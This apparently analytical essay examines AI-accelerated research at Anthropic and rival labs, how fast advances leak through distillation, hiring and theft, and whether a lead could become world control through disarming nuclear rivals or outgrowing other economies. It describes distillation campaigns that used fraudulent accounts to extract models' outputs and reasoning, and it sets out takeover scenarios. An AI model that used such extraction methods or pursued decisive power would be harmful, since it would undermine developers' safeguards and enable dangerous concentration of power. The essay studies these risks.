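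Cunningham and colleagues based their estimate of the actual figure on Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI on engineering work. Anthropic staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, though Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high. They concluded that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

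That conclusion is sensitive to r. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, the highest estimate, r is about 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7% a point, below the 9% they calculated. If the largest-scale figure of 2.5 is right, the required gain rises to about 18%. An average over a year and a half also hides any recent increase. The calculation is more useful for organising later measurements than for judging where things stood in September 2026.

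A loop can also pass the threshold in only a few skills. Cunningham and colleagues think acceleration is more likely in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics, than in AI ability generally. Progress in easily checked work may be enough to improve algorithms. A leader might then be far ahead at coding but much less far ahead at everything else, which would matter if, as Sotala argues, a decisive advantage could rest on one skill, provided it was the right one. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could lead to large differences in power.

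### What the laboratories measured

For a long time the main evidence on AI's contribution to research was researchers' own estimates, which are unreliable. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* describes a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools are much better now, but self-reports are still weak evidence. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed a risk report in which Anthropic had used a staff survey to assess its own speed-up, and found that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk.

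Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a large speed-up from AI that still fell short of doubling the pace of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and a statement that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up.

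METR staff were inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, examining data on training, computing power and unreleased models and interviewing researchers. A week later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave the most direct measurement so far. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR's estimate, also highly uncertain, that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The figure on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not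 the cause.

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes more than doubling the pace of research. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, points out that AI help doesn't directly give a company more chips or data. Training compute had been growing about 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. If a doubling of either contributes equally, algorithmic efficiency accounted for about 42% of progress. For overall progress to go twice as fast while compute grew as before, algorithmic efficiency would have to improve about 3.4 times as fast.

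METR's figure may exaggerate the real gain because the index covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look fast. METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in this finding and said its understanding of bottlenecks had changed several times during the work. Staff told METR that they still relied mainly on AI assistance rather than AI working alone. In informal polls, they estimated their speed-up from the newest internal model at about 12 times, which METR considered very weak evidence.

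Outsiders also can't check most of it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it made cuts to a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defended them in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap". He evidently thinks that the methods behind the speed-up would work elsewhere. If he is right, Anthropic's advantage from them lasts only until they become public or rivals find them too.

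Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that, as Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. She read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had done so. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In the system card for its newest released model, dated a day earlier, Anthropic had written that this model probably did not meet the threshold, as Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The two statements can both be true because the system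 card concerns a single model, while Anthropic's statement to investors concerns the company's overall pace.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote that a naive extrapolation of the curve put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Cotra gave a similar date for superintelligence if the acceleration compounds. METR's result doesn't establish that it does. If r is below 1, AI tools that have just become useful can still double a laboratory's pace once, but the gains would then start to fade unless the laboratory kept adding people and chips. The *Technical primer* that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November gives reasons why progress could slow as well as speed up, and notes that people still set research priorities. A second measurement a year later, with computing power and staff counted separately, would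 be much better evidence of compounding than the first.

### One laboratory's speed and its lead

METR compared Anthropic with its own past, but whether a lead grows also depends on how fast rivals are moving. Suppose a leader is three months ahead when its pace doubles. If the rival never speeds up, after a year the leader is ahead by 15 months of progress at the old pace. If the rival gets the same boost three months after the leader, the gap settles at six months of progress at the old pace, which the rival can cover in three months at its new pace.

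The rivals were speeding up too, though no outsider has measured them as closely. OpenAI estimated that between March and October 2026 its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25%), and the company said people remained central. The evidence for Google is thinner. The Random Archivist's *2027*, a personal newsletter, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. It also reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases.

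These reports fit several laboratories accelerating at slightly different times better than one accelerating alone. But they cover only what companies chose to disclose. The models behind Anthropic's speed-up were unreleased, and three of them finished training between July and October. A rival judging the company by its products would have seen older systems than the ones doing the research. How much of the three months is left depends on how soon rivals can use or imitate a leader's models, which is a separate question.

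A leading company can also choose to shorten its lead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that by holding back its Mythos model from February to June, the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research to make later models more capable. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't verify either promise, since only Anthropic knows the original schedule.

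Taken at face value, a six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. The effect of the 14-day wait depends on how fast software is improving. On the explosive curve above, software takes six months to double when a year is left, so a two-week wait hardly matters. With a month left, it doubles in about two weeks, so the same rule could set the leader back a whole doubling each time. Anthropic had already warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

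## How fast AI advances reach rival developers, 2023 to 2026

A laboratory that doubles its pace of research gains a lasting lead only if its rivals are slow to learn what it has done. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this without measurements, although some already existed. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how soon information about their technology reached competitors. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop something within 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

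Mansfield measured when information arrived, but using it takes longer. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* examines this later stage by tracing citations between companies. The most common lag was 3.3 years for scientific papers and 4.8 years for technology. A company usually has to build on an idea and publish its own work before it cites anyone, which probably explains much of the difference from Mansfield's figures.

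Even one year is a long time for an AI company. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and five successors by the following April, ending with GPT-5.5. If rivals had needed a year to learn how GPT-5 worked, they would have found out after GPT-5.5 was on sale. In practice, they have matched new models in less than a year, partly because having access to the product helps.

### What a rival gets from a released model

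Competitors can buy access to a company's best model and use its output to build their own. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict this use, and Anthropic does not sell its Claude models in China. Both rules are hard to enforce. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said they reached Claude through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 such accounts at once.

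A rival can use a competitor's model as a tool in its own research. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, producing scores that could be used to train DeepSeek's own model by trial and error (reinforcement learning).

The rival can also train its model directly on answers from the leader's model, a method called distillation. It sends the leader's model many questions and trains its own "student" model to produce similar answers. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a small example from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a version of Alibaba's Qwen model. Developers also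 commonly distil their own large models to make cheaper ones.

Copying can start almost as soon as a model is released. While Anthropic was monitoring MiniMax's campaign to copy Claude, it released a new version of the model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to that version. Most of the delay between a release and a rival's matching model is therefore time spent collecting data and training.

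Anthropic's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much each company could have gained. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from its 13 million exchanges, or about 7,700 tokens each. At that rate, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would contain about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek's 150,000 about 1.2 billion. The paper also reports that around 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. On these numbers, MiniMax and Moonshot obtained enough to make a difference to their models, while DeepSeek's use of Claude looks too small to explain much of its progress.

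### How far distillation closes the gap

Chinese developers have far less computing power than the American leaders. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also known as Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI concluded that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, probably reduces the computing needed severalfold, but not enough to make up for a tenfold disadvantage. Its evidence is patchy. One open model, Olmo 3, beat others of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only part of its method, so Epoch treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound.

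Small models trained by distillation also lose much of the original's ability. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science questions, while a Qwen model distilled from it, with nearly the same number of active parameters, scored 62.1%. A distilled version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8%. That version scored 83.9% on a mathematics test, against 97.3% for the original, so the mathematics results alone would overstate how much ability distillation had transferred.

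The growth rates from the last section can be used to convert a saving in computing power into time. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective computing power grows about 13.5-fold a year. A laboratory with a tenth of the leader's computing power would then be about 11 months behind. If distillation cuts the computing power it needs by a factor of three, the lag falls to about five and a half months, and a factor of six brings it down to about two and a half. The measured lags mostly lie in or near this range, so distillation is a plausible explanation for how poorer rivals stay close, but better algorithms of their own would have the same effect.

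In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory alleging that six Chinese companies had extracted capabilities from American models since late 2024 (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Caixin Global (2026) reports that the agencies called such distillation the core of these companies' strategy. They also alleged that Moonshot had used data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

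China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the charge over Kimi K3 and defended distillation as widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) covers the ministry's countercharge. After the September advisory, the ministry called the allegations groundless and threatened countermeasures, according to the Chinese state media article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

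When the dispute over Kimi K3 began, researchers interviewed by Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* pointed out that nobody had produced technical evidence for the claims, and some highlighted the model's own innovations. On 30 September, OpenAI made a more specific complaint against Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI said that it had disrupted a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning and had found related activity across more than 15,000 users. Moonshot has denied building its models through distillation.

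American companies were divided too. In July Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, co-signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, asking policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised collection of data. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data.

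Data on computing use support the second view. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu still used much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, which a company that mostly copied would have little reason to do. But companies can both copy and do original research, and distillation may let them manage with a smaller research budget.

Leading developers can make their models harder to copy. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports Anthropic's claim that new safeguards had cut the data harvested from Claude by 90% to 99%. It also cites anonymous sources who said the Chinese laboratories then turned to OpenAI, whose defences were weaker. No outsider has verified either claim. If both are true, one company's defences delay its rivals only until they find another seller with a comparable model.

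### Staff, publications and parallel discovery

Researchers carry methods with them when they change jobs, but they don't all move from leading laboratories to trailing ones. Epoch AI notes that some have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI, while richer laboratories recruit from poorer ones and from universities. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. These moves may therefore help a leading laboratory as much as its rivals.

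Hiring might help a developer catch up with its rivals. Meta recruited heavily for a new laboratory, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and released a model called Muse Spark in April 2026. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3), which had come out two months earlier. Recruits bring tacit know-how, unwritten practical skill that a rival can't get from papers or model outputs. But Meta could also afford enormous amounts of computing power, so its result does not show how much the recruits contributed.

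Published research helps leaders as well. DeepSeek has published some of its best-known methods, including GRPO, a way of training models by trial and error, and any laboratory can adopt them. Others can sometimes rebuild a method from a partial description. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months of its release despite limited public information.

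Sometimes a rival needs to know only that an advance is possible. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely known model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1 followed four months later, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, though it did not fully catch up. Open developers had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. Epoch AI compares o1-preview's effect to that of the first four-minute mile, because one laboratory's success leads others to put effort into something they had not thought worth trying. R1 may have needed a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is largely a guess.

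The clearest recent case of parallel progress involves a model that its developer kept from the public. Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview by February 2026. Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance* reports that the company first gave it only to selected industry partners because of its skill at hacking. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows both models exceeding the institute's earlier trends. Although Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, another American company reached a similar level about two months after Anthropic had it. Nobody outside the companies knows whether they used the same methods.

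Theft is harder to document because victims may not notice it or may not want to disclose it. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) mentions a former Google engineer whom the Justice Department indicted in 2024 on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. The best-known loss of a whole model, rather than know-how, came in 2023, when somebody posted the parameters of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sending them to approved researchers. Anyone with suitable hardware could then run LLaMA, but it was not the strongest model of its time, and nobody could learn from its parameters how to make a better one.

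### How long the measured lags are

Most measurements compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download. Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies with less computing power. Open-weight models are a convenient proxy for developers trailing the leader, though the leader's closest rival is usually another closed developer.

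Epoch AI calculated that the best open-weight model lagged the leading model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day, it counted the time since the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. An earlier Epoch AI calculation, covering January 2023 to October 2025, gave an average of three months.

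These figures would be higher without the word "significantly." Epoch recalculated the scores many times from randomly resampled test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The gap in ability looks larger still, averaging 8 points on the index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

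yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a personal page, gives a similar warning using another index. In June Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier with a score of 51, but the best closed model had already reached 60. A short lag behind an older model can hide a large gap if the leader has just jumped ahead.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares models' hacking ability on 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts allowed at each. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. AISI also ran longer tests, including a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. In these longer tests, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because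 it has fewer of them.

The four-month lag was shorter than the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025, while the lag of almost seven months was near the bottom of that range. AISI warned that open models might not match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Later evidence supports the warning. The Decoder reports that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 and found it far behind the leading US models at developing attacks. CAISI had reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.2. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on Epoch's cyber index at six to seven months.

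| What the measurement covers | Period or model | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's broad index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch's broad index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI's cyber tests | Models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI's narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated attacks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Almost 7 months |
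| Epoch's test of furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch's cyber index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The broad index relies largely on public tests that developers can practise for, which may be why it gives the shortest lags. Epoch suspects that open developers practise more, since their models tend to do worse on private tests. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Amodei put China six to twelve months behind on the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later Kimi K3 rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, but this did not contradict his estimate, because those benchmarks did not measure the same abilities. When the two institutes did measure them, his estimate held up reasonably well.

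The scores are also a poor guide to whether a model is useful for work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, despite the attention it received. They consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. If they are right, open developers needed another year and a half after reaching good scores in January 2025 to offer comparable products.

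### How often the leader changes

On Epoch's scores, the lead among closed developers changed hands four times in about 15 weeks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead from OpenAI's GPT-5 on 18 November 2025. OpenAI regained it on 11 December, Google took it back on 19 February 2026, and OpenAI returned to the top on 5 March.

Several of these changes were close to ties. GPT-5.2 Pro beat Gemini 3 Pro by less than one point, and the uncertainty on each score was several points wide. Still, the record is hard to reconcile with one company pulling steadily ahead, since such a company would not lose first place every few weeks. It fits Hanson's expectation that the lead would pass between projects. But nearly all of the record predates the accelerations that METR and OpenAI measured in the autumn of 2026, and it ranks only products.

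### What the companies keep inside

A developer's best system may never appear in such rankings. Epoch includes only models with enough public test results, and it notes that leading companies sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. For example, its list of models includes an "AI co-mathematician" from Google DeepMind that is marked as unreleased and has no index score.

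A rival's apparent lag can depend heavily on whether it is measured from when a developer first has a model or from the model's general release. Anthropic had Mythos in February and held it back until June. A rival that matched it in October would appear to be four months behind if measured from general release, but eight months behind from February. Anthropic would by then have newer internal models as well.

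Rivals also have unreleased systems, so the gap between developers' best internal systems could be smaller than the gap between their released ones. A company that releases its models as soon as they are ready will look closer to the front than it is, while one that delays release out of caution or secrecy will look further behind. Correcting for this would require knowing when each developer finished training its models, which companies seldom disclose.

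A laboratory that trains on Claude's answers can reproduce much of what Claude does on similar questions without learning how Anthropic trained it. Epoch AI points out that good reasoning across many kinds of task usually takes large-scale trial-and-error training, which an imitator has to run itself. A leader that improves its training methods can therefore produce the next model before its imitators can, even if their current models get similar scores. The imitators have to wait until the leader sells each new model to benefit from it.

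### What a four-month lag would be worth

Under the leak-delay rule, a lead equals the delay multiplied by the speed-up in research, measured in progress at the old pace. The next table applies the rule to the four-month lag. The middle column adds four months during which the leader keeps each model to itself, as with Mythos. The last column assumes that a training run takes three of the four months and cannot be shortened, while the remaining month shrinks as research speeds up. Epoch AI used three months as a plausible length for such a run.

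| Speed of research | Lag stays at 4 months | Leader also withholds models for 4 months | Lag shrinks except for a 3-month training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 4 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 2 times faster | 8 months | 16 months | 7 months |
| 10 times faster | 3.3 years | 6.7 years | 2.6 years |
| 100 times faster | 33 years | 67 years | 25 years |

At about twice the earlier pace, METR's estimate for Anthropic, the lead is worth well under two years in every column. Even with the withholding, it reaches Kokotajlo's 30-year mark only when research runs nearly fifty times faster. If the whole lag shrank in proportion to the speedup in research, the lead would be worth four months at any speed.

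The last column probably overstates the leader's advantage. If every advance needed a three-month training run to take effect, the leader would have to wait for its own runs too, and its research could hardly go a hundred times faster. The bottom rows are more plausible if the lag comes mostly from secrecy or rivals' weaker AI than if it comes mostly from physical limits shared by everyone. The measured lags do not separate these causes, and the rivals they cover were using AI tools similar to the leaders'.

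### Leakage in forecasts of a large lead

Writers who expect a large lead generally do not assume that secrets will stay safe without protection. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that American laboratories protected their work so badly that China could steal it. He worried about the algorithmic ideas then under development as well as finished models, because rivals who had those ideas would need much less computing power. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, two years of secret improvements are equivalent to having about nine times as many chips.

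He wanted laboratories to adopt near-military security, with strict vetting of staff and data centres cut off from the internet. He thought a lead of years depended on policy and would disappear without such measures. They would work best against spies and departing employees, but would do little to prevent distillation, because a company that sells access to its model has to let customers see the answers. To prevent that too, the company would have to withhold the model or find a way to tell imitators from customers, as Anthropic claims to have done.

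In *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed fictional scenario that Kokotajlo wrote with four colleagues, the leading American company keeps its strongest models for its own research, and Chinese spies steal the parameters of one of them early in 2027. The theft helps the leading Chinese developer stay in the race, but the American company has more chips and soon has a better model. By the autumn the Chinese developer is about two months behind.

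In the story, the American company is by then making about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Under the leak-delay rule, two months therefore equal almost nine years of progress at the earlier pace. The scenario can combine heavy leakage with a large lead only because research has accelerated so much. Faster research also makes a stolen model go out of date sooner. The thief gets everything the leader knew on the day of the theft, but to keep up it needs to steal again or use the model to do its own research.

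*AI 2040* (2026) proposes transparency about AI research, which would make the spread of knowledge a deliberate choice. If developers shared their methods with one another as they found them, the delay before rivals learned of an advance would fall towards zero, and any remaining lead would come almost entirely from computing power and skill. If they showed their methods only to inspectors, outsiders could see how large the lead was, but rivals would be no closer to catching up. Bostrom's worry about openness applies to the first arrangement, because developers without a lead may be less willing to slow down for safety unless they also agree on a pace.

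In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world about as gradually as electricity did. They use "diffusion" mainly to mean adoption by people and organisations. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect hospitals, courts and companies to adopt AI slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also doubt that governments could keep powerful AI in a few hands, because the knowledge needed to build it is widespread and the cost of reaching a given ability keeps falling. They would rather make society resilient to misuse than rely on keeping models scarce.

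The open-weight lags support them on this last point. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models' performance within a year. The argument about slow adoption is harder to apply to a race between laboratories. An AI company needs no regulator's approval to use a new coding agent, its staff are unusually good at using such tools, and a mistake in an experiment rarely hurts anyone. AI research may be the only industry where a new model changes the work within days, and in Kokotajlo's scenario no other industry has to change quickly for the lead to grow.

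## Whether a lead could be turned into world control

Turning a better model into power over other countries would take much longer than using it for research, and the leader would have to finish before its rivals caught up. The main proposed routes are disarming the other nuclear powers, outgrowing them economically, or taking over a powerful state from inside.

### Disarming a nuclear rival

Nuclear weapons let a weak state set limits on a much stronger one. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, explained why in a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on matters Russia considers vital, because pressing too hard risks nuclear war. This protection depends on a secure second strike, the ability to absorb a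 nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. Goldstein and Salib (2025) conclude in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that if artificial general intelligence leaves deterrence intact, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world.

To remove a rival's second strike, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all its submarines, mobile launchers and missile silos at once, cut its leaders off from them, or shoot down whatever survived. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that cost, not physics, has kept this out of reach. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, a country building a missile shield will run out of money first. He expects AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, but only for the country with the better AI. In his example, interceptors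 then cost $100,000, so the owner of the missiles has to spend ten times as much as the owner of the shield.

That example needs the cost of an interceptor to fall a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, but Pimpale forecasts a tenfold cut, which would only make interceptors as cheap as missiles. His evidence for the tenfold cut is also incomplete. At two rocket companies whose accounts he examined, research and administration made up roughly half to 70% of spending. If AI made all of that work free and changed nothing else, costs would fall two- or threefold. The rest would have to come from cheaper production and components. He thinks this is possible because a device that satellites use to find their orientation can sell for over $100,000 and contain parts worth a few thousand.

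With such savings, he expects a leading country to be able to build fleets of radar and laser satellites that search for submarines, underwater drones that follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could also carry much smaller warheads, so a first strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions. This would weaken the moral barrier to ordering one.

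Winter-Levy and Lalwani think AI would help with many of these tasks but would not make an attacker confident enough to try. To see how demanding the task is, suppose the rival has 10 submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 110 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 33% |
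| 99.9% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99% |

One surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, and if interceptors stopped 95% of them, ten would still land. Real failures would probably not be independent. If one trick hid many launchers at once, complete success would be more likely than in the table, but a failure would leave the rival with far more weapons.

An attacker would also struggle to find out which row of the table described its situation. It can't rehearse against the real targets, and testing malware on a rival's command network might look like the start of an attack. The defender's countermeasures can be cheap: netting over roads, decoy vehicles, faster mobile launchers, recordings of submarines played underwater. Cutting off the leadership may not prevent retaliation, because British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister, and the Soviet Union built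 a system to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* also cites RAND researcher Edward Geist, who thinks AI may improve military deception as much as detection.

The reply is strongest if the attacker insists on escaping retaliation altogether. Many academic theorists think only a complete escape would matter, since even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would devastate the United States. American policy has long aimed at damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that held this view might attack, or threaten to, while far from certain of escaping retaliation. Better AI does not determine how much damage a leader would accept, which is a political question.

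The length of lead required depends on what the attacker has to build. Satellite networks and missile defences take years, and rivals would see the work and respond. Winter-Levy described a quicker route, in which a country suddenly becomes much better at analysing the images and signals it already collects. Rivals might not notice, so a lead of months could open what he calls a window of vulnerability. But the country would still have to test the system, change its military plans and persuade its leader to rely on it when launching hundreds or thousands of warheads. From the 1960s to the 1980s the United States was sometimes very good at tracking Soviet submarines, partly because they had to pass through narrow waters, but it never came close to being able to disarm the Soviet Union.

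Two nuclear states with equally good AI would be less likely to disarm each other, because Pimpale's cost advantage would disappear. They could still end up in a war that neither wanted and that would give nobody control of the world. Fear of losing its deterrent may be enough to make a state build more warheads, give junior commanders launch authority, or plan to fire on the first warning of an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* therefore treats beliefs about AI progress as a source of nuclear risk separate from the progress itself.

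### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country might also gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone, simply by becoming almost the whole of the world economy. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* starts from the idea that output could buy more AI and robots, which would produce more output, so that growth would keep speeding up. It uses the curve

*Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k·Y₀·t)*

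where *Y₀* is an economy's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant that is the same for everyone. A larger economy grows faster on this curve, so a gap in size widens. The next table follows a leader that starts with 60% of world output while the rest of the world trades as one bloc with 40%.

| Leader's output | Rest of the world's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 60% |
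| 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The same arithmetic works against a leader that starts below half. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three-quarters would outgrow it if they traded with one another and had the same technology. According to a Forethought analysis, a lead in AI could plausibly take the United States past 50%. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and the analysis estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. A 25% share can't rise eightfold, but an economy that grew eightfold relative to everyone else would go from a third of their combined size to eight-thirds, or 73% of world output. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

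No country makes everything it needs, so a leader that stopped trading would lose output at first. The author imagines output falling to a third on all sides, which would leave each side's share of the total unchanged. If output were then doubling every year or faster, the leader might consider the loss minor.

Diffusion is the more serious obstacle, and the author is unsure whether a leader could overcome it. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems abroad. If they sold to German manufacturers, for example, the AIs would show German workers how to build better robots, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany too. To prevent this, the US government would have to block very profitable sales, which might then go to Chinese competitors. The author thinks such restrictions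 would most likely come from a bloc of allies extending today's controls on chip exports.

How long the effort would have to last depends on how fast factories, robots and power stations can multiply. The author estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AI matched human workers. At that steady pace, the leader in the table would need six to seven years to grow a hundredfold. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, as on the explosive curve, it would need about two years. Either way, the leader would have to keep its technology from spreading for far longer than the few months that now separate AI developers.

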